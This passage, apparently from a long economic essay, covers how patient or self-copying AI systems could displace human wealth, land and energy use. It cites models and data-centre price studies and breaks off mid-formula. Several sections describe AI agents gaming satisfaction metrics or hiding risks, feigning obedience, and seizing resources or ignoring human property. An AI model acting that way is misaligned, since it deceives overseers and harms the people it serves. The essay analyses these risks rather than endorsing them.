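The human share of wealth shrinks because people sell what they own. Suppose a family owns property that brings in $20,000 a year. Without AI systems, and with no growth in output, the return would settle at 2 per cent and the property would be worth $1 million. The family would choose to spend 2 per cent of its wealth a year, which equals its income, so it would never sell. When patient AI systems enter the market, the return falls to 0.5 per cent and the property's price rises to $4 million. Spending 2 per cent of its wealth now means spending $80,000 a year, four times its income, so the family sells a little of the property each year. After about 92 years its spending is back to $20,000, and from then on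 it spends less than it would have without AI.

The rule probably exaggerates how far people would let this go, because it treats very low consumption as unpleasant but survivable. If the family needed $20,000 a year to live, it would have a strong reason not to sell at all. At a return of 0.5 per cent, the self-support condition requires $4 million, which is everything the family owns. With $2 million, the family would receive only $10,000 a year and could not support itself indefinitely, however patient it was.

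### Whether AI systems would be more patient

AI systems need not be patient. An AI trained to complete tasks may not aim to accumulate anything, and an AI-run company may pay its profits to human owners. An AI that expected its developer to replace it might also prefer to spend soon. A 3 per cent yearly chance of shutdown reduces the value of future wealth to an AI as much as adding 3 percentage points to its yearly discount rate, unless it cares what its successor does with the money.

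The most patient AI system matters more than the average one. Suppose 1,000 AI systems start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year, and 999 of them reinvest half their income while one reinvests everything. That one starts with 0.1 per cent of their combined wealth and owns half of it after about 138 years. If AI systems vary in patience and keep their property, market selection will favour the patient ones even if nobody designed them to be patient. Selection would favour patient humans too, though people grow old and their heirs may not share their habits.

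People might also save more once they expected AI to replace their work. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that believe their control over AI labour will depend on their wealth when the technology arrives. If a household that is 10 per cent richer receives 10 per cent more AI labour, everyone has a reason to save beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model then rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent when wealth brings no such advantage.

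In Maresca's model, the extra saving is largely wasted because all households save more and none gets ahead. The same saving would help preserve the human share of wealth if households were competing with AI owners, whom the model does not include. But the model's households hold the beliefs of forecasters who follow AI closely, and Maresca notes that most people probably don't share those beliefs.

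### Whether a voluntary decline counts as crowding out

The family in the earlier example sold its property voluntarily, and for about 92 years it consumed more than it could have without AI. Economists would normally count a voluntary trade as a gain for both sides. On that view, the family became poor later because it chose to consume more earlier.

That defence covers the people who sold and spent the money, but not their great-grandchildren, who inherit a quarter of the wealth and had no say. People make such choices for their descendants today, but those descendants can usually earn wages, and after full automation they could not.

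If the only buyers had been humans as impatient as the family, the family would have had no reason to sell and would have kept its $20,000 a year. The arrival of more patient AI buyers lowered the human standard of living in the long run, so this is crowding out in the economic sense, even though it involves no theft or mistake. It is easier to prevent than theft, because a family could place its capital in a trust that forbids heirs to sell it.

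### When machines can pay for more machines

The previous examples assume that capital alone finances new capital. Today, workers' savings also finance investment, through pension funds and bank deposits. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without workers' savings, a point they call *breakaway*.

In their model, income goes to ordinary capital, to human workers and to "artificial labour", meaning AI systems that do the work of people but that investors can build and own like machines. Each kind of income has its own fixed saving rate. The breakaway surplus is

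B = saving from capital and artificial labour − cost of maintaining and extending automation

The economy reaches breakaway when B is no longer negative. Suppose the owners of capital and artificial labour save 40 per cent of that income:

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 96 |
| Income of human workers | 40 | 20 |
| Income of capital and artificial labour | 60 | 76 |
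| Saving from capital and artificial labour | 24 | 30.4 |
| Cost of continuing automation | 26 | 28 |
| Breakaway surplus | −2 | +2.4 |

Edhan and Hellman's equations imply that automation can need workers' savings at first and later fund itself, even though total income has fallen. Output can fall if the machines are less productive than the people they replace. But income also shifts to owners, who save more of it for automation, and this extra saving can outweigh the effect of the lost income.

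Breakaway may also not happen. If automation cuts wages before machine income has grown enough, it reduces the savings that fund it and may stall. Automation stays past the threshold only if each further step adds at least as much saving from machine income as it adds to the cost of continuing.

Breakaway can happen without full automation and without falling wages. In the model, adding artificial labour raises workers' total income if machines are only moderately good substitutes for people, and lowers it if they are close substitutes. When ordinary capital earns 35 per cent of income, the dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of about 2.9. At that elasticity, if human work becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to AI work, employers use about 2.9 per cent less human work relative to AI work.

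People may also keep a job after machines can do most of its tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, and each job has five core tasks drawn at random, people still fill about 41 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent, they fill about 5 per cent. As automation nears completion, workers' total income can vanish because so few jobs remain, while pay in each remaining job holds steady or rises.

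Investors who expect wages to shrink might start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still a net benefit to them. In a separate part of the paper, raising money from workers costs more than using retained profits, and giving it up quickly is expensive, so these investors start cutting back early.

The model assumes the saving rates and does not specify who owns the machines, so even after breakaway, humans could own all the artificial labour and receive everything it earned. Breakaway matters for the human share because AI owners who had reached it could keep expanding without persuading any person to save or lend. Before then, workers collectively have some bargaining power because they are a source of funds.

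### Whether an economy needs human customers

Businesses can grow without human customers by selling to one another. Suppose a power company, a chip maker and a robot builder each sell $30 billion of goods a year, half to each of the other two. All the goods are sold, although no person buys any of them. If part of what the companies buy adds capacity instead of replacing worn-out equipment, all three can grow. This possibility weakens the common objection that machines cannot take over an economy because unemployed people cannot buy what the machines make. Leontief's worry about lost purchasing power, mentioned earlier, rests on the same idea as that objection.

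What an economy produces goes either to consumption or to investment. If people consume $30 billion less and the owners of machines invest $30 billion more, total spending is unchanged. In an AK economy, where output is proportional to capital, this shift would make the economy grow faster.

The objection is stronger for the transition period. A car factory whose customers lose their wages cannot immediately switch to making robots. If human consumption fell faster than orders for machines rose, factories would stand idle and investment might fall too. The resulting recession could slow automation. Edhan and Hellman's model cannot be used to estimate how serious this would be, because it leaves out consumer demand. It shows when machine owners have enough savings to keep investing, but not whether doing so would be profitable.

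Human investors build factories because they expect someone to want the products. An economy that only made more machines would be pointless to them, but not to an AI system whose goal was to run more copies of itself or do more research. If humans owned all the machines, the owners would be the customers. That would protect the owners but not people without capital, who could end up buying nothing while a few very rich people bought everything the economy made.

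### A human economy beside an AI economy

In a dual human–AI economy, Growiec and colleagues expect the share of capital owned by AI systems to rise towards 100 per cent as human work becomes negligible compared with AI work. The AI economy grows rapidly and becomes increasingly self-contained, while the human economy stagnates. AI systems capture all the benefits of the faster growth. Inequality among humans may rise at first and then fall.

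The paper derives only part of this from its equations, which imply that the owners of computers and robots eventually collect nearly all the income. But the paper deliberately leaves saving and markets unspecified, so the equations cannot show whether those owners will be humans or AI systems. If humans and AI systems earned the same return and saved the same fraction of it, their shares of wealth would not change.

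Losing wages could make the human share of wealth shrink faster and leave people with less to spend. Suppose humans own $100 of capital that earns $10 a year, receive $15 in wages and save a fifth of their income. They save $5, so their capital grows by 5 per cent a year. If the wages disappear and their saving habits don't change, they save $2 and their capital grows by only 2 per cent. AI systems that started with 1 per cent of the wealth and reinvested a 10 per cent return would then catch up in about 57 years instead of 92. Humans' capital would have only tripled by then. Their spending would drop from $20 to $8 a year when the wages disappeared, and would take about 46 years to recover.

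Stagnation also depends on the two economies staying separate. If people can rent their machines to AI systems or buy shares in AI-run companies, they earn the higher return too. They would miss out only if the law, a lack of information or the AI systems' own choices kept them from investing, or if they owned capital that the AI economy could not use, such as offices and suburban houses.

Growiec and colleagues add that two economies on a finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that capable AI systems might then stop respecting human property. In that case the saving rates would no longer matter.

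### When AI agents use up output meant for people

AI systems could also reduce what people consume without owning anything. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do more work than people can afford to check. Some of that work looks useful and uses real resources but does not serve human purposes. An AI tutor, for example, might raise pupils' satisfaction scores by giving them the answers, or an AI-run investment fund might earn steady profits by taking a hidden risk of ruin. The amount diverted in this way is

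X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of AI labour in use, s is the share of its work that people can check, and τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. The diverted output comes out of the same total as human consumption and investment:

growth of capital = output − human consumption − X − wear on capital

Some invented figures show how the diversion could grow:

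| Output | AI labour (L) | Alignment (τ) | Share checked (s) | Diverted (X) | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 | 98 |
| 600 | 500 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 105 | 495 |
| 700 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 540 | 160 |

From the first row to the second, the diverted amount grows more than fiftyfold, but the amount left for people and investment also grows fivefold. From the second row to the third, output still rises, but the amount left falls by two thirds. Official statistics would show growth throughout. Humans might legally own every company in this economy, so the amount available to them could fall while their share of wealth stayed at 100 per cent.

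Catalini and colleagues attribute the fall in checking to how people gain experience. In their model, the cost of checking a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the result to become clear, divided by the expert's experience. Suppose checking a design costs $2,000 and a firm will pay up to $3,000. If AI takes over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from, and nothing replaces that practice, experience eventually declines. If experience halves, the check costs $4,000 and the firm stops doing it. Meanwhile, more computing power lets AI take on more tasks, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens.

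Firms could use AI to check AI, which would be much cheaper. But a checker built like the system it checks may miss the same errors, which would make the work appear safer than it is. Simulated practice for junior staff, or tools that reveal mistakes sooner, would reduce the problem.

The size of the diversion depends on two assumptions, neither of them estimated from data. The paper assumes that agents drift from human intentions as the gap widens and that each unit of misdirected AI labour takes one unit of output away from other uses. Its historical examples include the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses at prices set by an algorithm. These show that firms can lose a great deal by trusting automated decisions too far. But Zillow's losses were visible enough for the company to close the business, while the model's worst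 outcome requires losses that stay hidden, or that firms can pass on to others, until they have spread through the whole economy.

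## How AI demand for land and energy could raise the cost of living

AI systems could make food more expensive by competing with farmers for land. Suppose an acre of wheat yields 50 bushels a year, and the farmer pays $150 in rent and spends $250 on everything else. He needs $8 a bushel to break even. If a power company that supplies AI systems offers the landlord $1,150 a year to cover the acre with solar panels, the farmer has to match the offer or leave. If enough landlords receive such offers, farmers will keep leaving until wheat is scarce enough to sell for $28 a bushel, the new break-even price. Someone who owns the acre gains $1,000 a year in rent, far more than the extra cost of his bread, while a person with no land pays more for bread and gets no rent.

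In slides for the Technology Policy Institute, Korinek (2021) expects the gains from AI to go to the owners of land and energy in the long run. This can hurt people even if wages don't fall. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, consider an economy where producers can make more of every input they use, so output grows quickly and wages hold steady. Workers may still be worse off because they need land for housing. Rich owners outbid them for homes near the city centre, so workers have to move to the outskirts and commute longer.

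Growth figures could hide the problem. Korinek argues that the prices of what machines use fall faster than the prices of what humans consume. If incomes grow by 5 per cent a year while food prices stay the same and chip prices fall by 30 per cent a year, a family that spends its income on food can buy 5 per cent more each year, while an AI system that spends its income on chips can buy 50 per cent more.

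### How many humans and machines the land can support

Korinek's model of a shared economy uses the production function introduced earlier, in which output depends on the fixed factor T, the numbers of humans and machines (Lₕ and Lₘ) and their productivities (Aₕ and Aₘ):

Y = Tᵅ · (Aₕ · Lₕ + Aₘ · Lₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Each human has a subsistence cost sₕ and each machine a subsistence cost sₘ. A population grows if its members receive more than this, shrinks if they receive less, and otherwise stays the same size. Both populations are therefore stable when

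sₕ · Lₕ + sₘ · Lₘ = Y

and each human and each machine receives exactly its subsistence cost.

Many combinations of humans and machines satisfy this equation. Korinek calls the efficient ones the *Malthusian frontier*. On this frontier, the economy could not support more humans without supporting fewer machines, or the reverse. One end is the *human maximum*, the largest human population the economy can support. There, machines receive only their upkeep, while humans receive their own wages and all the rent on T. At the other end, the *machine maximum*, machines receive all the rent. In between, humans and machines share ownership of T.

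Korinek's slides contain no numerical example, so the figures below are illustrative calculations from his equations. Suppose α is 0.5, Aₘ is 8, and T, Aₕ and both subsistence costs are 1. One unit of humans might stand for a billion people.

Without machines, output equals the square root of the human population. One unit of humans produces 1 and needs 1, so the population is stable. Two units would produce only 1.41 and need 2, so the population would fall back to one unit.

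Now suppose humans own all of T and all the machines. They gain from adding machines until the newest one produces only enough to cover its own upkeep:

0.5 × 8 ÷ √(Lₕ + 8 · Lₘ) = 1

At that point output is 4, and the economy supports about 2.3 units of humans and 1.7 units of machines. The human population has more than doubled, although each person's wage covers only an eighth of what they need to live on. Rent covers the other seven eighths.

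The rest of the frontier shows what happens if machines own part of T and spend everything they receive on maintaining themselves and making more machines:

| Human share of T | Humans | Machines | Output | Human wage, as a share of subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 77% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5 | 10% |
| 52% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 6 | 8.3% |
| 27% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7 | 7.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 8.0 | 8 | 6.3% |

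Output doubles from the first row to the last while the human population falls to zero, so an economist who looked only at output would prefer the last row.

Machines help humans in this model only if they are productive enough. A human-only economy gains from its first machine when

(1 − α) · Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

which in this example means that Aₘ must be above 2. If Aₘ is 1.5, the first machine adds 0.75 to output and costs 1 to maintain, so humans who owned everything would not build it. Machines that owned land could still support themselves at that level of productivity, but they would leave less for humans.

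The model assumes, much as Malthus did, that the human population grows whenever people have more than they need. People in rich countries have not behaved this way. If humans owned everything but kept their population at one unit, each person could consume about 2.1 times the subsistence cost.

### Why humans might disappear in the long run

Korinek then asks what happens if machines keep becoming more productive forever. In a more general version of the model with many goods, he finds that human wages and human numbers both tend to zero unless one of these conditions holds:

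- Humans remain at the human maximum, which means that AI systems have no property rights and humans collect all the rent.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make the goods that humans consume.
- AI systems cannot do without some good that only human labour can help to produce.

His slides give this result without proof. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes the outcome as a modern version of Malthus's catastrophe, in which the vast majority of humans fall below subsistence.

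In the simple example, the first condition would protect the human population but not wages. If Aₘ rose from 8 to 101 and humans still owned everything, the economy could support about 25 units of humans, but the wage would fall to about 1 per cent of subsistence, so people would live almost entirely on rent.

The second condition would hold if AI systems used only things that people barely use. Korinek and Stiglitz mention silicon as a scarce input that matters little to humans. But AI systems also need energy, which people need for heating, transport and growing food. Even if AI systems ran entirely on solar power, their panels could compete with crops for land.

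The third condition resembles the bottleneck tasks discussed earlier. If only human technicians could keep a chip factory running, AI systems would need to keep some humans alive and pay them enough to work. Like the building inspectors' high pay, this protection would last only until a machine could do the job. It might never extend to other people.

### How much land humans would have to keep

Humans in the example can survive with much less than the first condition requires. In the fourth row of the table, they own 27 per cent of T and support one unit of people, as many as lived there before machines existed.

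The share of T that people need to own shrinks as machines improve. If Aₘ is 101, an economy with one unit of humans has 99 units of machines and produces 100. Half of that output, 50, is rent. People need 1 and their wages provide only 0.005, so the other 0.995 must come from rent. Owning about 2 per cent of T is enough.

If humans instead kept 27 per cent of T and their population stayed at one unit while Aₘ rose from 8 to 101, each person would consume nearly 12 times the subsistence cost. People would be much richer than before, even though their wages would be close to zero and AI systems would own most of the economy.

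For human numbers to tend to zero in this example, the human share of T must therefore shrink at least as fast as machine productivity grows. The simple model can't explain why the share would shrink, because ownership of T is one of its assumptions. Korinek suggests that AI systems might accumulate resources through greater productivity or patience, extract income by being more intelligent, or take resources by force.

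Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why humans might willingly sell land. One is impatience, as in the earlier example of the family that sold its property. The other is that AI systems may earn more from the same land and so offer more for it. If a field brings in $1,000 a year for a human and $3,000 for an AI system, and both want a return of 5 per cent, the human would pay at most $20,000 for it and the AI system up to $60,000.

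The higher offer alone does not make the seller poor. If he puts the $60,000 into an investment that pays 5 per cent, he receives $3,000 a year, three times what the field earned him. He loses if he spends the money or if the rent on land later rises faster than the income from his investment. The second danger is greatest in the economy Korinek describes, where machines become abundant but land stays scarce.

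The example may also understate how hard survival would be, because it assumes that everything humans consume comes from the same output that machines expand. Suppose growing enough food for one unit of humans takes 10 per cent of all land, however productive machines become elsewhere. Humans who owned 2 per cent of the land could then feed only a fifth of that population, even if they spent all their rent on land for food. To feed everyone, they would have to keep a larger share of the land, earn other income or find ways to grow food on less land.

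Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to gain an advantage over humans because human biology changes slowly. A person needs about as much food as ever, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. In their account, humans benefit at first, because AI systems raise productivity and put little pressure on the resources that people need. As AI systems multiply, competition for land and energy makes both increasingly unaffordable for humans. The human population may then shrink without anyone starving, because people who feel they cannot afford the space and education they want for their children have fewer of them.

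### Whether scarcity would stop the copying

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues for letting AI agents own property and make contracts. He thinks agents with their own goals would then have less reason to deceive people or rebel. Kaspar Brandner objected in the comments that such rights would lead to a population explosion of AI agents, which would demand more rights and perhaps eventually receive the vote. Because resources are limited, Brandner argued, human wealth and power would shrink.

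Barnett answered that the argument would apply to humans too. A human population that grew by 1 per cent a year would multiply more than 10⁴³-fold in 10,000 years, so it would run out of resources long before then. AI systems could reach the same limit much sooner. He suggested that governments could cap the number of humans or AI systems if necessary.

He also distinguished between relative and absolute wealth. A growing AI population would reduce the human share of the world's resources, but he expected it to raise the living standards of people already alive. Economists generally find that population growth encourages innovation, allows more specialisation and expands markets. He noted that owners of capital benefit most from this growth.

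Korinek's model supports part of this reply. When humans owned all the land, introducing machines more than doubled the number of people the economy could support, but people who had only their wages would still have starved. Past population growth also may not show what would happen if land were scarce, because natural resources now receive only a small share of world income. If that share approached 100 per cent, as Trammell and Patel expect, the benefits of a larger population would go almost entirely to landowners.

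Barnett also argued that secure property rights would slow the copying. When resources become scarce, their prices rise, and making another AI agent becomes less profitable, which follows from the copying condition.

The same price rise would affect households, however. The AI worker in the earlier example earned $7,300 a year and spent $6,300 on hardware and $1,000 on electricity. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the worker uses 10,000 kWh a year. If its hardware cost fell to $1,000 a year while its earnings stayed the same, its owner could pay up to $6,300 for electricity, or 63 cents per kWh. If nobody could build more power stations, competition between such owners would push the price towards that level, where copying would stop. At that price, the annual bill for a household that used as much electricity would rise from $1,000 to $6,300.

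Scarcity therefore limits the number of AI agents, but it doesn't ensure that people can still afford what they need. In this example, better hardware makes the problem worse, because owners who spend less on chips can pay more for electricity.

Brandner doubted that prices would limit copying enough even for that. He argued that people may create too many agents because they may not pay the full cost of the resources those agents later use or claim. His concern is strongest if the public has to support the new agents. Another participant, Larks, suggested giving AI agents rights such as property and contract but no right to healthcare, housing or cash. An agent that could not pay for its electricity would have to shut down, and its creator could not make the public pay instead.

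That rule would still not protect people from higher prices. A company that buys land for a data centre pays the market price, but the purchase also raises rents for nearby tenants. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, an effect on other people that works through prices. In the simplest model of Korinek and Stiglitz, adding one more machine that can do human work lowers the total pay of existing workers and raises the income of other owners by the same amount. The economy loses nothing overall from this transfer, so nobody has a market incentive to stop it.

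Brandner eventually accepted that people's absolute wealth might rise, provided the law kept protecting them. He still feared that a fast-growing AI population would win enough political control to remove that protection. He also thought people could lose their freedom while remaining rich, which he compared to living in a golden cage. Cheap land and energy would not resolve either objection, because both concern power rather than scarcity.

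### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Data centres give an early sign of how AI demand affects households. They used about 4.5 per cent of American electricity in 2024, and their consumption had more than doubled in five years. The Electric Power Research Institute projects that they will use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030.

The price pressure is clearest on the grid run by PJM, which serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM (2025) reported in December that its forecast of peak demand had risen by about 5,250 megawatts from one auction to the next, and that data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase.

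Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, or 49 per cent, of the total cost of three auctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). The next auction, in July 2026, cost $16.4 billion, of which the monitor attributed about $6.3 billion to data centres, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). That brings the amount attributed to data centres over the four auctions to about $29.4 billion.

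The July auction hit the price cap of $325 per megawatt-day, the price of keeping one megawatt available for a day. PJM estimates that the price would have been $554.72 without the cap, about 70 per cent higher, according to Techstrong IT. Even at the capped price, the region was 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needs for a reliable supply, BTW Media reports.

The effect on household bills is smaller than these billions suggest. PJM (2026) points out that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale electricity costs, which are only part of what customers pay. Businesses, including data centres, also pay some of the cost. Jeff St. John of Canary Media reported that some PJM customers could expect their bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 per cent in the year from June 2026.

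Over a longer period, data centres appear to have lowered electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10 per cent increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced residential prices by about 0.4 per cent. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160 per cent in the average customer's state, which would have lowered prices by about 6 per cent.

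Simply comparing states could be misleading, because companies may build data centres where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947 to predict how many data centres each state has. They argue that, after accounting for population and the size of a state's economy, these plans affect electricity prices only through the number of data centres. The plans are a fairly weak predictor, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A statistical test designed for weak predictors still rejects the idea that data centres raised prices. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute.

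Extra demand can lower electricity prices because it spreads a grid's large fixed costs over more electricity. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on power lines and $400 million on generating 10 billion kWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another billion kWh. If this adds only $60 million of generating costs, the utility can charge everyone about 9.6 cents. If the utility also has to spend $100 million a year on new lines and power plants, the price rises to about 10.5 cents.

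The two sets of findings are compatible. From 2015 to 2024, grids could often serve new data centres for less than the average cost of their existing supply. PJM's recent auctions cover later years, when demand has outpaced the construction of new power plants. Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate how much household electricity costs in Texas could rise if companies complete all 371 data centres they have announced. Together these would use up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 per cent of the increase, and the cost of strengthening the transmission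 network accounts for the rest.

The increase depends heavily on where companies can build, and falls to 0.92 cents if they can put new gas plants beside the data centres. It also varies with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five weather years that Zhou and colleagues tested. The effect rises sharply near the end of the expansion. Wholesale prices add 0.76 cents to household costs when three quarters of the announced data centres are built, and 1.12 cents when all of them are.

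The increase for households also depends on how costs are shared. If data centres did not help to pay for the transmission network, it would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. This is a small, real-world version of Brandner's worry that those who create AI agents will leave others to pay for them. The head of Monitoring Analytics has proposed a separate capacity auction for data centres so that they would pay more of the costs they create.

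### What has happened to land and water

The electricity studies do not measure how data centres affect the price of land or water. Watten and colleagues mention water consumption only as one reason communities have opposed new data centres, along with noise and air pollution, and this opposition is not evidence that water has become more expensive. Any effect on water prices would vary greatly from place to place, because water is costly to move over long distances and a town with a small reservoir has less to spare than one beside a large river.

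In his 2018 slides, Korinek cites rising land prices in Silicon Valley as consistent with his model. These prices are weak evidence that humans and machines are competing for land. Land there is expensive largely because well-paid people want to live near their work and local rules limit how many homes builders can add. If machines replaced those workers, land prices might fall.

A data centre can also go where land is cheap, as long as it has electricity and a good network connection. The Montana pasture mentioned earlier sells for about $1,000 an acre, so a hundred acres would cost about $100,000, a tiny fraction of the price of the chips in a large data centre. AI demand is more likely to raise land prices around good grid connections than to make farmland scarce, at least until solar panels cover far more land than they do now.

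### From slow construction to permanent scarcity

Current shortages are mostly of power plants and transmission lines, which companies can build. In the Texas model, if nobody built anything new, unmet demand would equal 9.5 to 13.4 per cent of what the grid could supply. Adding generation, batteries and transmission lines would meet all of it for about $4.5 billion a year. If companies could add only generation and batteries, and could build new gas plants only at existing sites, the cost would average $16.7 billion.

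This supports a limited version of the argument. When AI demand grows faster than supply, it can raise household costs, and people who own no power plants or data centres may pay more while the owners gain. The increase can last for years because getting approval for a power line and building it takes much longer than ordering chips. But such a shortage ends when construction catches up, whereas Korinek's long-run result requires inputs whose supply nobody can expand.

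People own the companies that buy electricity for data centres, so today's prices show how machine capital competes with households, but not what AI systems would do with their own property.

A lasting rise in the share of world income that goes to natural resources would be better evidence of permanent scarcity, as would energy prices that stayed high after years of heavy investment in new supply. Either would also raise the wealth a person needs to meet the self-support condition.

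### Physical limits and expansion into space

Human energy use is still far from a physical limit. Korinek and Stiglitz put it at about 0.1 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They add that AI might remove one resource limit after another, much as new technology has so far kept fossil fuel shortages from halting growth.

Fast growth would use up this margin quickly. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, so if energy use doubled every two years, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 20 years. If the present share were a tenth of what Korinek and Stiglitz say, reaching that limit would take less than seven more years. People would face a shortage sooner, because crops need some of that sunlight.

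Access to the much larger supply of energy in space could limit how much AI systems would pay for energy on Earth. Suppose AI companies could run data centres in orbit on solar power that cost them 20 cents per kWh, including launching the equipment. They would have no reason to pay more than about 20 cents on the ground, so households could still buy electricity at roughly that price. If orbital power cost $2 per kWh, the price on Earth could rise much further before AI companies moved to orbit. Cheap launches would therefore protect people on Earth from larger price rises, even if they owned nothing in space.

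This protection works only while companies can add capacity in space at about the same cost. Land for food and housing would need a similar alternative. Expansion into space also cannot keep up with exponential growth forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so when the time since departure doubles, the volume of space within reach grows at most eightfold. An AI population that doubled every ten years would grow about a thousandfold between year 100 and year 200, and about a millionfold between year 200 and year 400. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the physicist Max Tegmark's view that the final limit is the energy and matter AI systems can ever reach.

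## Which AI systems multiply, and whether they keep helping humans

A population of AI systems can change its behaviour as it grows, even if no system changes its aims. Suppose 1,000 AI systems go through cycles of training and use, and each can earn enough in one cycle to pay for two systems in the next. Of these, 999 give up a tenth of their earnings to do work that benefits people, so each pays for only 1.8 systems on average. The other, because of an error in its training, spends everything on copies. After about 66 cycles, or 33 years if a cycle takes six months, its descendants make up half the population.

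This outcome can happen even if no system has it as a goal, because the systems that copy themselves most become the most common, much as market selection moves wealth towards those who save most. But the example assumes that nobody notices the error or stops the copying.

### Hendrycks's argument and the case of the dog

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and become selfish. Boudry and Friederich explain and dispute his argument in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how many offspring they have, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different models, drop some, and base new ones on those that did well.

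Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to let AI make more decisions and to choose the most effective agents, including deceptive ones. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. In nature, animals mostly help relatives or others who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead AI systems to help people once the systems were far more capable.

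Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions apply to both dogs and wolves. Breeders have produced obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or not breeding from them. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this test AI is still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

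AI development also differs from natural selection because engineers can make large, deliberate changes and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lines of descent. Competition can even favour safety. Airlines have become much safer while competing for passengers, and security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

The airline comparison is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A passenger who chooses an unsafe airline risks his own life, but a firm with a ruthless AI negotiator may profit while its suppliers lose. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its developers understand it less well.

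A capable AI might also pretend to be obedient so that people keep using it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so its pretence cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but an AI that became selfish for some other reason could still pretend in this way. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become gravely dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power.

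### Helpfulness as insurance

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to examine when this would be true, and find that dependence is not enough. Suppose some AI systems make people healthier, and healthier people build more power stations. Every AI system can use the electricity, including those that did nothing for people. The helpful systems have used resources that their rivals kept, so they multiply more slowly unless people give them something the others don't get.

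In the model, AI systems that help people benefit mainly by being repaired after failures. A *lineage* is a group of AI systems that share software and infrastructure, so a single flaw or power failure can disable them all. People then restore some of them, favouring those that helped. Helping therefore works like insurance, because it slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but saves part of it after a failure.

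Suppose each system pays for two systems in the next normal cycle, or 1.8 if it helps people. A shared failure occurs in one cycle out of 20, and people then restore every system that helped and no others. A lineage that starts with one system's worth of computing power would grow as follows:

| Share of systems that help | Size after 19 normal cycles | Size after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 524,000 | 0 |
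| 25% | 324,000 | 81,000 |
| 50% | 198,000 | 99,000 |
| 100% | 71,000 | 71,000 |

The lineage in which half the systems help ends up largest. In general, if people provide only repair, the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hₐ/hₕ)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of its output that a system gives up by helping. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. The ratio hₐ/hₕ compares the lineage's capacity to repair itself with the human capacity to repair it.

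In the example, p is 0.05, c is 0.1, s is 1 and hₐ is 0, so f* is 50 per cent. If s falls to 0.95, f* falls to about 45 per cent, because some unhelpful systems are repaired anyway. If the lineage can also do a fifth as much repair work as people can, f* falls to about 24 per cent.

Selection favours no help at all unless people's accuracy is above

s = [(1 − p)c(1 + hₐ/hₕ) + p] ÷ [(1 − p)c + 2p]

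With p at 0.05, c at 0.1 and no self-repair, this threshold is about 74 per cent. There is also a limit on self-repair. Helping disappears once hₐ/hₕ reaches

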